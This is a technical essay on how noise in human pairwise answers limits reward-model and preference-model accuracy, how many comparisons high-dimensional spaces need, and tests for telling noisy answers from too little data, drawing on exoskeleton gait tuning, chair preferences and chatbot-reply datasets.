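If the probability p that a person chooses their more likely option is 0.8 for every pair, they give the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The ideal model always predicts the more likely option, so it matches the person's answer 80% of the time. The person's own repeat answer is a worse predictor because it is sometimes the less likely option.

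But 68% agreement can also arise if people are certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They then repeat their answers on all of the first group and half of the second, which again gives 68%. The ideal model is also right on all of the first group and half of the second, so the ceiling is only 68%.

These two cases are the extremes, and in general

Agreement ≤ Ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2 × Agreement − 1)) / 2

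The lower limit holds because predicting the likelier answer is at least as accurate as using the person's other answer as the prediction. For the upper limit, let m be the probability of the likelier answer on a single pair. The person's two answers agree with probability a = m² + (1 − m)², so m = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. Because m grows more slowly as a rises, a mixture of easy and hard pairs has a lower average m than a set of equally difficult pairs with the same overall agreement.

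| Repeated answers | Agreement | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies, all 75 pairs | 68.0% | 68–80% |
| Chatbot replies, first answer "much better" | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| Chatbot replies, first answer "slightly better" | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| Ankle exoskeleton comfort, "no change" dropped | 60% | 60–72% |

The ranges in the table depend on three assumptions. One is that the two answers are independent. If people remember what they chose and repeat it to be consistent, both the measured agreement and the estimated ceiling will be too high. A three-day gap between the answers reduces this problem but may not remove it.

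The formula also assumes that preferences don't change between the two tests. Suppose someone answers consistently on any one day but changes their mind about 32% of the pairs over a month. Their test–retest agreement is 68%, yet a model could in principle predict their answers on either day perfectly. If researchers collect the training and held-out answers in a single session, a retest weeks later may make the ceiling look lower than it is.

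Finally, the formula assumes no ties. All 75 first answers in the chatbot retest favoured one of the replies, but on the second visit people could also answer "about the same", which counted as a mismatch. The published figures don't separate these answers from those where people switched to the other reply. In the main dataset, 18% of answers were ties. If 18% of the second answers in the retest were also ties, the rest would have matched the first answers about 83% of the time.

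Ties can make a large difference in other studies too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time and opposite answers 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one person called a tie and the other didn't. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. Dropping the ties gives a more useful figure, but it also removes many of the hardest pairs, so the resulting ceiling applies only to pairs where people are willing to choose.

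We can estimate how much of a model's error comes from noise by comparing its accuracy with the retest rate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also trained a model to predict which reply each person would prefer. The researchers tested it on 291 pairs where the person had called one reply "much better", all from people whose answers the model had not seen in training. It was right 72.8% of the time, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% retest rate.

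That comparison may overstate how close the model is to ideal, because the retest rate is only the lowest estimate of the best accuracy a model could reach. An ideal model would be wrong on between 15 and 26 of every 100 pairs, while this one was wrong on 27. Noise in the held-out answers could therefore account for between just over half and nearly all of its errors.

The model's results suggest that the ceiling is somewhat below the top of this range. Its accuracy was 88.8% on the quarter of pairs where it was most confident, which implies about 67% on the rest. The 85% limit applies only if people are equally consistent on every pair, and this difference in accuracy suggests they aren't.

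However, the 73.9% comes from only 46 repeated answers. Sampling error gives a range of about 60% to 84%, and agreement of 84% would allow a ceiling as high as 91%. The selection of pairs is also a problem because the researchers chose pairs with strong first answers, which may be more reliable than the answers people give on a second visit. Suppose 95% of "much better" answers favour the reply that the person usually prefers, but only 77% of second answers do. The two answers would match about 74% of the time, even though an ideal model could predict 95% of the first answers.

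The ceiling depends only on noise in the held-out answers. Noise in the training data can do much less damage when there are many training answers. When Wu randomly swapped 10% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Swapping 10% of the held-out answers instead would have lowered a model's measured accuracy from 70% to 66%. An exoskeleton wearer who gives 29 answers provides much less data for averaging out mistakes.

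### Agreement between people

Reward-model developers often report the rate at which different people agree, which is not the same as test–retest agreement. Suppose half of people always prefer mesh chairs to leather ones, and the other half always prefer leather. Everyone would give the same answer when asked again, so test–retest agreement would be 100%, but two people chosen at random would agree only 50% of the time. A model could predict every answer if its input identified the person answering, but otherwise it could do no better than chance.

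In general, if p is one person's probability of choosing the first option, then for any given pair

Agreement with oneself − agreement with another person = 2 × the variance of p across people

This gap is due to lasting differences between people, so treating all disagreement between people as noise overstates how inconsistent each person is. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) presents a formal model of checking annotators by giving each the same pair twice, and points out that this removes differences between annotators from the check. Agreement between people is still useful for a model that isn't given the annotator's identity. The limits derived above also apply to this agreement, with p now the probability that a randomly chosen person picks the first option.

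According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the people who supplied training comparisons for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained by RLHF, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by people whose answers they had been trained on, and 69.6% of choices by people whose answers they hadn't. Agreement of 72.6% allows a maximum possible accuracy of up to 84%, so the reward models could have had up to 11 points left to gain, even though their accuracy was close to the rate at which people agreed with each other.

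One way to narrow the range is to ask several people about each pair. OpenAI researchers did this for part of an earlier dataset, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). A single labeller agreed with a researcher 72% of the time about which of two summaries was better, and the majority answer of three labellers agreed 77% of the time.

If labellers and researchers have the same choice probabilities, we can compare this increase with two extreme cases. If all pairs are equally difficult, agreement of 72% means that each person gives the likelier answer with probability 0.83. A majority of three then gives it with probability 0.92 and matches a single researcher 78% of the time. If people always agree on some pairs and answer the rest at random, taking a majority leaves agreement at 72%. The observed 77% is close to the first case, which puts the ceiling near the top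 of its range of 72% to 83%. This estimate is rough because the agreement rates have margins of error of a few points and researchers may have had different standards from labellers.

The same researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. After discussing their comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time, so some of their disagreement may have come from details one person missed rather than from fixed differences in taste. But the 95% can't be used in the formula, because people who have discussed their answers no longer give independent ones.

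Agreement varies just as much in newer work. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests reward models for video by deliberately making some videos worse. Human viewers gave the expected answer on 84% to 100% of pairs, depending on the kind of damage. But when people compared videos from three trained generators, their agreement was only 59.4%. Each rater ranked the generators consistently, and most of the disagreement was between raters. An agreement rate therefore applies to a particular set of pairs and people, and researchers can't use another study's rate to estimate their own ceiling.

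The damaged videos also show that noise in human answers can't explain every error. People did better than the best reward model on every kind of damage, scoring 98% to the model's 89.6% on one kind. With only 45 human-rated pairs for each kind, some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

Comparing two models on the same held-out answers can also give a lower bound on the accuracy ceiling without a retest. *DualEval* (2026) reports how accurately a proprietary and a public reward model predicted human choices, excluding ties. Depending on the subject, the proprietary model scored 71.5% to 87.5% and the public one 57.3% to 70.8%. On 195 coding pairs, the proprietary model scored 73.9% and the public one 57.3%. An ideal model would do at least as well as the proprietary one, apart from sampling error, so about 17 of the public model's 43 errors per 100 coding pairs can't be due to noise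 in the held-out answers.

It is much harder to show that a model has reached the ceiling. For *The State of HUMAINE*, Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, collected about 50,000 definite choices between chatbots from people who had talked to both. The accuracy of its predictions levelled off at about 66%. Its researchers tried several kinds of model, including a language model that read both conversations and the person's past reasoning, but accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. All these models may have lacked the same information, such as whether an answer fitted the person's own situation. The researchers accept that they can't distinguish such missing information from inconsistent answers without a test–retest study, which they haven't run.

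As further evidence that 66% is close to the limit, they note that a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variance in people's ratings, and they say the match is "probably not a coincidence". The similar numbers are weak evidence, though, because a share of variance and a share of correct predictions are different quantities. A model can explain little of the variance in people's ratings and still predict most of their choices, or the reverse.

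### Small held-out sets

Even if a model has reached the ceiling, its score on a handful of answers can be far from its true accuracy. In the LineCoSpar validation, the model was right on only one of four comparisons for one of the six wearers. If its true accuracy were 80% for every wearer and the answers were independent, the probability of getting none of four right would be 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and the probability of getting exactly one right would be 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.0256. The model would therefore get at most one right for about 2.7% of wearers.

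Such a score is rare for any one person, but there were six people. The probability that at least one of them would score this way is 1 − (1 − 0.0272)⁶, or about 15%. With the group's actual rate of 20 correct answers out of 24, the probability is about 9%. The result is mildly surprising, but it isn't strong evidence that the model was worse for this wearer than for the others.

It also isn't evidence that the model was equally good for everyone. With one correct answer out of four, a 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from below 1% to about 81%. A model that had learned this person's preferences backwards, with a true accuracy of 20%, would get exactly one of four right about 41% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a model with an accuracy of 80%. The score fits the backwards model much better, but with six wearers tested, one could have scored this low by bad luck. Pooling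 all six gives 20 correct answers out of 24, and the interval is still wide, at about 64% to 93%.

If the true accuracy is about 80%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes around 60 held-out answers, and to within 5 points takes nearly 250. A reward-model developer can easily collect that many. For a single exoskeleton wearer, even 60 is about twice the number of comparisons LineCoSpar used for training.

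## How many comparisons does a high-dimensional space need?

Noise in held-out answers limits the score that even a perfect model can reach. How close a model can get to that limit depends on how well the available comparisons cover the space. The number of comparisons needed depends more on how utility varies across the options than on how many options there are. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, but if utility can be any smooth function of the settings, it grows exponentially with the number of settings.

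### How much 29 answers can reveal

A comparison carries at most one bit, so the 29 answers that a LineCoSpar wearer could give about a million possible gaits carried at most 29 bits. Twenty answers could single out one gait in a million if each ruled out half of those remaining. If the gaits' utilities are unrelated, however, a comparison rules out only the loser, and finding the best gait takes 999,999 comparisons. Ranking all million gaits would take at least 18.5 million comparisons.

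Noise reduces the information further. If a wearer picks the better gait 80% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.28 bits about which gait is better, so 29 answers carry at most about 8 bits. At best, that narrows a million equally likely favourites to about 3,700.

A question can rule out many options at once only if the model assumes some connection between them. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, assume that each person has an ideal point and tends to prefer options closer to it. If a sitter consistently prefers a 44-centimetre seat to a 46-centimetre one, their ideal height must be below 45, so one answer rules out every height above that. Canal and colleagues prove that after i answers about d settings, the mean squared error in the estimated ideal point is at least

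d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

This limit holds however the questions are chosen. It assumes that each setting has a range of length 1 and that every ideal point is equally likely at the start. With six settings and 29 answers, the smallest possible error per setting is just under 1% of the range. Real errors will be larger, partly because the limit assumes that every answer gives a full bit of information. With the 768 features of the small GPT-2, the same 29 answers reduce the smallest possible error per feature by less than 3%. Halving that minimum takes d answers, or six for the exoskeleton and 768 for GPT-2.

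This calculation also takes as given how much each setting matters to people. If that is unknown, there is more to learn. Describing people's sensitivity to each setting and each pair of settings takes d(d+1)/2 numbers, and one person's ideal point takes another d, for a total of 27 with six settings. In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove that when each person answers d or fewer questions, the answers generally reveal nothing about the sensitivities, even if everyone shares the same ones and infinitely many people take part. This is because each new person adds another unknown ideal point.

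Language models have far more features than the number of questions any one annotator answers. Reward models usually avoid the problem this result raises by fitting one utility function to all annotators, so each new annotator adds answers but no new unknowns.

### Why the share of options tried is misleading

Thirty gaits are 0.003% of a million, but that share depends on how finely the engineers divided each setting. If they doubled the number of levels per setting to 20, there would be 64 million gaits, and the same trials with the same wearer would cover a share 64 times smaller. A better measure of coverage would account for how far the model can generalize from each trial.

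In a Gaussian-process model, this distance depends on the kernel's length scale, ℓ. Under the widely used squared exponential kernel, the utilities of two options a distance r apart have a correlation of e^(−r²/(2ℓ²)). The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

Suppose each setting runs from 0 to 1 and ℓ is 0.15. A single setting then has 1/0.15, or about 7, distinguishable steps, and six settings have (1/0.15)^6, or about 88,000, distinguishable cells. A trial in the middle of a cell has an average correlation of 0.78 with the other points in the cell, so the number of cells is a rough guide to how many trials a full map would need. The number of cells, unlike the number of gaits, doesn't change when engineers add more levels to a dial.

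| Length scale | 1 setting | 2 settings | 4 settings | 6 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 | 44 | 1,975 | 88,000 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 11 | 123 | 1,372 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

With six settings, 30 trials can cover at most 0.03% of the cells if the length scale is 0.15, but nearly half of them if it is 0.5. Coverage therefore depends heavily on the length scale, which researchers often have to assume.

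The wearer may also be indifferent to some settings. If only two of the six affect comfort, the model has 44 cells to learn about at a length scale of 0.15, but it must also learn which two matter. The number of directions in which utility changes appreciably is called the effective dimension, and it can be much smaller than the number of settings.

### Linear and smooth utilities

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the standard result for a utility that is a weighted sum of d known features. With n comparisons, the smallest squared error any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n, so twice as many features require twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy. The result assumes fixed, bounded features, bounded weights, and choices that follow a suitable link function, such as the logistic or Gaussian.

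This theorem bounds the error in the estimated utility differences, averaged over the training pairs. If none of those pairs differ in armrest height, however many there are, a model can satisfy the bound even if its estimate of how armrest height affects utility is wrong.

Other results for linear utilities rely on different assumptions. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn to predict noisy comparisons for a broad range of feature distributions. In *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) allow the same item to appear in several comparisons, as most exoskeleton gaits do. The pairs are then no longer independent, which makes the proof harder. For N items with normally distributed features, they show that about dN log³N/ε² comparisons are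 enough to estimate the weights to within ε, up to a common scale. This number is still proportional to d, and other methods may need fewer comparisons.

If the utility can be any smooth function, information about one region reveals little about distant ones. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove a result about finding a nearly optimal option in this case. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the utility function fits a known kernel and is not too complex by that kernel's measure. For the Matérn family of kernels, the number of comparisons needed grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

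1 / ε^(2 + d/ν)

Here ν is the smoothness of the kernel, and ε is how far the best option's chance of beating the chosen one may exceed 50%. If ν = 2.5 and ε = 0.1, the best option beats the chosen one at most 60% of the time. With the constants unchanged, going from one setting to six then multiplies the number of comparisons by 100, and going from six to 20 multiplies it by about 400,000. For a linear utility, the formula is d/ε², so the same steps multiply the number by only 6 and about 3. The squared exponential kernel describes even smoother functions than the Matérn family. Its formula contains d only as the exponent of a logarithm, so the number of comparisons still grows exponentially with d, but with a smaller base.

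The Matérn formula matches the known lower limit for searches that use numerical scores, which is surprising because a score seems to reveal much more than a comparison. Earlier guarantees for comparisons were worse partly because of lopsided pairs, where the answer is almost certain in advance, so it adds very little information. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the resulting penalty factor can exceed 22,000, and one earlier guarantee included its square. Kayal and colleagues remove this penalty by gradually discarding options unlikely to be the best, so that later comparisons are between close competitors.

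However, the match is only in how fast the number of trials grows, so comparisons could still take several times as many trials as scores. Kayal and colleagues also call the match an informal justification, because the lower limit for scores assumes a different kind of noise.

Theoretical results on reward models show the same exponential growth. Sun and colleagues assume that the true utility is a smooth function of the features, as does *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025). In Sun and colleagues' proof, the number of connections the neural network needs to approximate such a function with an error of 1/M grows as M^(d/β), where d is the number of features and β measures smoothness. With 768 features and β = 2, each tenfold reduction in error would multiply the size of the network by 10^384. Real reward models make useful predictions with far smaller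 networks, so the utilities they learn are presumably much simpler than an arbitrary smooth function.

### Assumptions that reduce the number of trials

Yao and colleagues prove that if only k of the d features affect utility, the best guaranteed error falls from d/n to (k/n) × log(d/k), ignoring constants. If 92 of 2,048 features matter, this is about a sevenfold reduction.

The method that achieves exactly this rate must search every possible set of k features, which is impractical. Yao and colleagues therefore used a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They tested it on human choices between chatbot replies, using 2,048 features from the language model Llama-3.2-1B and training only the final layer. With 800 to 3,200 comparisons, the penalty improved held-out accuracy by at least 3%. The gain was only 0.9% when they retrained the whole network.

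The fitted model kept about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. Under the theory, the penalty should weaken as the data grow, so the model may keep as many features as the data can support. These results therefore don't show that people care about only 100 or so features.

Pretraining helps because it gives similar texts similar features before anyone collects preferences. The dimension that matters for learning can also be far smaller than the network's number of parameters. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a study that trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among 80 images. The network reached an AUC of 0.92 on a test set, meaning it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 92% of the time.

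Structure in the items can also make shared sensitivities learnable. Wang and colleagues show that if the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions, researchers can learn the sensitivities within each group from a few answers per person, then combine the groups to recover the full set, provided the groups together cover enough directions.

Another approach is to assume a smoother utility in larger spaces. If each of d settings runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random options is d/6, so options get further apart as engineers add settings. With six settings and a length scale ℓ of 0.15, two random gaits are typically so far apart that their utilities are almost uncorrelated. Increasing ℓ in proportion to √d keeps the typical correlation constant.

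*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this simple change to longer length scales lets Gaussian-process searches perform well on problems with more than 6,000 dimensions, sometimes with only about as many trials as dimensions. Without it, basic Gaussian-process searches sometimes do worse than random search beyond ten dimensions, and classical theory predicts errors that grow exponentially with dimension.

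Doumont and colleagues went further and assumed a linear function. An ordinary linear model searches badly because it always proposes an option with at least one setting at its minimum or maximum. They fixed this by mapping the options onto a sphere, which has no edges. The linear model then matched or beat the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions.

These experiments used numerical scores, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons. They also tested whether the search found good options, and a model can guide a search to good options without being accurate across the whole space. Doumont and colleagues point out that a linear model can represent either a linear function everywhere or a curved one locally.

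### Finding one good option

Finding one good option can take far fewer trials than learning preferences across the whole space. Suppose a wearer tries 30 random gaits, answers with perfect consistency and keeps the preferred gait after each comparison. The final gait has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of being in the top 10% of all gaits, and on average it is better than 97% of them, whether there are six settings or six hundred.

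A consistent wearer could therefore have matched the 83% result in the LineCoSpar validation without any model, so that result doesn't show that 30 trials were enough to learn preferences across six dimensions.

Random search stops working when good options are rare. If a gait is comfortable only when each of 20 settings is in the right half of its range, only about one gait in a million is comfortable. Almost all of the top 10% of gaits would then be uncomfortable.

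More informative questions can also help. *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues, 2020) lets a person move along a line through the space and choose the best point on it, as with a slider. An answer on a slider with ten distinguishable positions can carry up to 3.3 bits. The model treats each answer as a comparison between the chosen point and every other point on the line.

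In simulations with 2 to 20 dimensions and 100 questions, every version of the slider method clearly beat a search based on pairwise comparisons. The type of question may not explain the whole difference, because the pairwise method learned to classify pairs directly, which doubles the number of inputs, while the slider method learned one utility function over single options. Even in two dimensions, the pairwise method was far from the best point after 2,000 random comparisons.

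Mikkola and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two experts and one non-expert positioned a molecule on a copper surface. Each person answered 24 questions, adjusting the molecule's six settings one at a time. The researchers then used a physical simulation to move each person's preferred arrangement to the nearest stable one. The experts' arrangements led to energies of −1.01 to −1.03 electronvolts, compared with about −0.77 for the non-expert (lower is more stable). Both experts already knew the best solution, so the experiment shows that the method can capture what someone knows, but not that it can help them discover a preference.

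### Searching near a good starting point

Local search avoids most of the space by looking for improvements near the current best option. With six settings and a length scale of 0.15, the whole space has 88,000 cells, but a box with sides of 0.3 has only 64.

In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) developed several searches of this kind for pairwise comparisons. Their most reliable method, TuRPBO, searches within a box around the current best option. It doubles the box's side lengths after a run of wins by new options and halves them after a run of losses. Other methods compare nearby options to estimate which direction leads toward better options, then take a step that way.

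All the judges in these experiments were simulated. Their choices followed Thurstone's model, with noise whose standard deviation was 10% of the range of scores. If two options differed by 10% of the range, the judge chose the better one about 76% of the time.

Menn and colleagues first tested search methods on random smooth functions with 8 to 96 dimensions, allowing about ten trials per dimension. Local search did best on functions with many dimensions and a short length scale of 0.1. Even in eight dimensions, the space of such a function contains 100 million cells of that width, and the search had only 82 trials, so no method could have mapped it. On smoother functions, with a length scale of 0.5, local search had less of an advantage and sometimes did worse than global search because it got stuck near a poor starting point.

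They also tuned controllers for two simulated walking robots, one with 33 settings and the other with 102. Each search began from the best of 5d random trials and then ran for another 10d, where d is the number of settings. On the 102-setting robot, TuRPBO averaged a score of 275 over ten runs, compared with 122 for the best global method and 113 for quasi-random search. This difference is about four standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. On the 33-setting robot, TuRPBO scored 768 and the best global method 630, but scores varied so much between runs that the gap could easily be due to chance.

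Local search also avoided many bad trials on the larger robot. The local methods' total scores across all trials ranged from about 32,000 to 40,000, while every global method had a negative total. This would matter for an exoskeleton, where a person has to walk in the device during each bad trial.

The advantage depended on the starting point. When the searches began from two random options, the methods that estimate an uphill direction had worse final scores than random search. TuRPBO was more robust, but on the 33-setting robot its final score was no better than random search's.

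Menn and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be less consistent than their simulated judges, may change their answers depending on context and may be unable to tell similar options apart. People also couldn't easily complete the 495 trials used in the 33-setting search, which would take more than 16 hours at the LineCoSpar pace of 30 an hour.

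## How can noisy answers be told apart from too few trials?

More trials can fix only the errors that come from missing information, so researchers need to work out how many wrong predictions come from missing information and how many from noisy answers. The predicted probabilities don't show this, since both causes push them towards one half.

### Two reasons to predict 50%

Suppose a Bradley–Terry model with c = 1 predicts 50% for two pairs of chair settings. In the tied pair, the utility gap is known to be 0, so the sitter is indifferent. In the untested pair, the gap is equally likely to be +3 or −3, so the sitter strongly prefers one setting, but we don't know which.

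Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. If the sitter chooses A with probability p, the entropy of the answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain.

Let p be the choice probability under one plausible utility function, and let E stand for the average over all the utility functions that remain plausible. The model's prediction is E[p], so the total uncertainty about the answer, called the predictive entropy, is H(E[p]). If we learned the utilities exactly, the remaining entropy would be H(p), which is E[H(p)] on average. The difference between these two amounts is the mutual information between the answer and the utilities. Rearranging gives

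H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + mutual information

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, uses this split. The expected entropy, E[H(p)], is the aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew the utilities. The mutual information is the epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average of log₂[P(answer, utilities) / (P(answer) × P(utilities))], which stays the same if the answer and the utilities swap places. Mutual information therefore measures both how much knowing the utilities would reduce our uncertainty about the answer, on average, and how much we can expect to learn about the utilities by asking the question.

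For the tied pair, p is known to be 0.5, so the expected entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. For the untested pair, p is either 0.953 or 0.047. The entropy is 0.28 bits in both cases, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 bits.

| | Tied pair | Untested pair |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of choosing A | 50% | 50% |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
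| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Prediction after the sitter chooses A once | 50% | 91% |

As the last row shows, we can learn nothing about the tied pair from more data, but for the untested pair, a single choice of A raises the probability of a +3 gap from 50% to 95.3%. The probability that the sitter chooses A next time is then 0.953² + 0.047², or 91%.

The split has no term for misspecification, so it can count misspecification as noise. One example is the sitter who always prefers chair A to B, B to C and C to A. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three chairs the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. With plenty of data, the mutual information falls almost to zero, and the split attributes nearly all the uncertainty to noise, even though the sitter gives the same answer every time a pair is repeated.

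### Four tests

Researchers can look for evidence of each cause by repeating comparisons, plotting a learning curve, sorting the errors, and simulating the experiment. The table shows the result to expect when one cause produces most of the errors.

| Test | Noisy held-out answers | Too few trials | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the comparisons the model got wrong | The person often switches to the predicted option | The person gives the same answer again | The person gives the same answer again |
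| Refit on growing subsets of the data | Accuracy flattens at the ceiling | Accuracy is still rising with the last trials | Accuracy flattens below the ceiling |
| Sort errors by uncertainty and predicted utility gap | Most errors have small predicted gaps and low uncertainty | Most errors have high uncertainty | Too many errors have large predicted gaps and low uncertainty |
| Simulate the same design with known utilities | Accuracy falls when noise is added to the held-out answers | Accuracy is low even with consistent answers | Real accuracy is lower than in the noisy simulation |

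Noise in the training answers mostly looks like too few trials, because both leave the utilities uncertain and more data reduces the error from either. To separate them, researchers can repeat some of the training comparisons or run the simulation with and without the noise.

### Repeating comparisons

Suppose the model gives a sitter an 80% chance of choosing chair A over chair B, and the sitter picks B. If the model is right, the sitter will choose A in about 80% of repeats. An indifferent sitter will choose A in about half, and one who prefers B might choose A in only 20%.

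Telling indifference from a noisy preference takes many repeats of the same pair. Someone who is indifferent between A and B has a 6% chance of choosing A at least 11 times in 15, while someone who prefers A with 80% probability has an 84% chance. Using 11 choices of A as the cutoff for a preference would therefore sometimes lead to the wrong conclusion, even with 15 repeats.

It is more efficient to repeat many of the missed comparisons once each and pool the results. Suppose the sitter picks their usual favourite 80% of the time on every pair. If all 20 misses came from noise in the held-out answers, the sitter should choose the predicted option in about 16 of the 20 repeats. If the model had every preference backwards, they should choose it in about 4. A result of 11 would suggest that noise caused around 58% of the misses, since 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.55. With only 20 repeats, this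 estimate could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points or more, but is still far more informative than the original list of errors.

This test could have helped with the LineCoSpar wearer for whom the model got three of four validation comparisons wrong. If that person had repeated those three comparisons several times and kept rejecting the predicted gait, noisy validation answers would have been an unlikely explanation for the errors. But the repeats would not have shown whether the model had too little data or the wrong form.

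### Why single answers are not enough

Without repeated comparisons, noise and missing information can be impossible to separate, even in a huge dataset. Suppose a person compares N pairs of unrelated options, each once. They might be indifferent on every pair, or they might have a strong preference on every pair, with a gap of +3 or −3 at random. In both cases, each answer is a fair coin toss to the researcher, so any particular set of N answers has probability 2^(−N). The researcher therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the answers, however large N is.

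Repeating a few comparisons is enough to tell noisy answers from too few trials. An indifferent person gives the same answer twice 50% of the time, while a person with utility gaps of 3 does so 91% of the time. Over 20 repeated pairs, we would expect about 10 matches if the answers are noisy and 18 if there were too few trials.

Even without exact repeats, most models can partly identify noise because they assume that similar options have similar utilities. Suppose the sitter prefers a 44-centimetre seat to a 48-centimetre one, and later prefers a 48.2-centimetre seat to a 44.2-centimetre one. A model with a long length scale treats these as nearly the same comparison, so the reversal counts as noise. A model with a very short length scale can fit both answers with a utility function that changes sharply over 2 millimetres. The noise estimate therefore depends on how smooth the utility function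 is assumed to be, unless the same comparison is repeated exactly.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, propose a way to fix the scale of the utilities and the noise, since comparisons reveal only the ratio between them. In their model, each response has an average utility r and its own standard deviation s, which can reflect disagreement between annotators. They prove that two yes-or-no labels for each response are enough to determine both. The labels record whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing each threshold, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which the cumulative normal distribution equals q₁ and q₂, then

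s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

For example, the threshold could be 0 for an acceptable chair and 1 for a good one. If people call a chair acceptable 84% of the time and good 50%, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If they call a second chair acceptable 69% of the time and good 50%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0, so r is still 1 but s is 2. The two chairs have the same average utility, but opinions of the second vary twice as much.

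In a simulation, the two-threshold model recovered both the averages and the standard deviations, while models trained only on comparisons did not. For real data, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from other reward models or from language-model judges. The proof assumes that these labels and the comparisons reflect the same varying human opinion, but scores from other AI systems don't vary the way people's opinions do, so the resulting s may not measure human noise. People could supply the labels instead, much as the exoskeleton wearers in ROIAL sorted gaits into four categories.

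Even with ideal labels, s describes only the variation in people's judgments, not the model's uncertainty from having too little data, so this method can't replace the other tests.

### Learning curves

To draw a learning curve, researchers fit the model to random subsets of the training data, for example a quarter, a half and all of it, and test each version on the same held-out answers. If accuracy is still rising when all the data is used, more data of the same kind should help. If accuracy levels off at the accuracy ceiling, the remaining errors come from noise in the held-out answers. If it levels off well below the ceiling, misspecification is a likely cause.

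A curve can also flatten because the trials leave a gap in coverage. If every training trial used seats between 42 and 48 centimetres high, adding more of these trials may not improve predictions about a 55-centimetre seat. The curve will then level off below the ceiling even if the model has the right form. Researchers can check for this by adding some trials with higher seats.

The curve can also look flat when the model is still improving, but very slowly. If the avoidable error falls at the rate from the earlier Matérn result for 20 settings, doubling the data would remove only 7% of it. For a model 10 points below the ceiling, that is a gain of 0.7 points, which is hard to detect even with a thousand held-out answers.

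In a search such as LineCoSpar, the first ten trials and the last ten cover different parts of the space. A learning curve drawn in trial order therefore mixes the effect of having more data with the effect of having different data.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model did not improve when they added unchecked comparisons but kept improving when they added checked ones. They collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets and kept 26 million after a long checking process. On an early version with 16 million pairs, they measured the average score on a set of reward-model benchmarks as they added data. Training on 12 million extra unchecked pairs did not beat the starting model, which had learned from a seed set of roughly 80,000.

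The unchecked data must have caused the plateau. Checked data led to higher scores on the same benchmarks, so the plateau was not the accuracy ceiling. Liu and colleagues used the standard Bradley–Terry training method throughout, so the form of the model doesn't explain the plateau either.

Random labelling errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If a fraction q of the answers are flipped at random, the signal in the data is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so it takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many answers to learn the same amount. With 40% of answers flipped, it takes 25 times as many. Even then, 12 million pairs would carry about as much information as 480,000 clean ones, six times the size of the seed set. A complete plateau suggests that many labels were systematically wrong, that the new pairs repeated information the model already had, or that the new pairs had little to do with what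 the benchmarks test.

Some direct evidence points to systematic errors. When the researchers took pairs that had failed the checks, reversed their labels and added them to the training data, the scores rose further. Reversing a random label produces another random label, so this should help only if the original labels were wrong more often than right, at least by the standards of the benchmarks.

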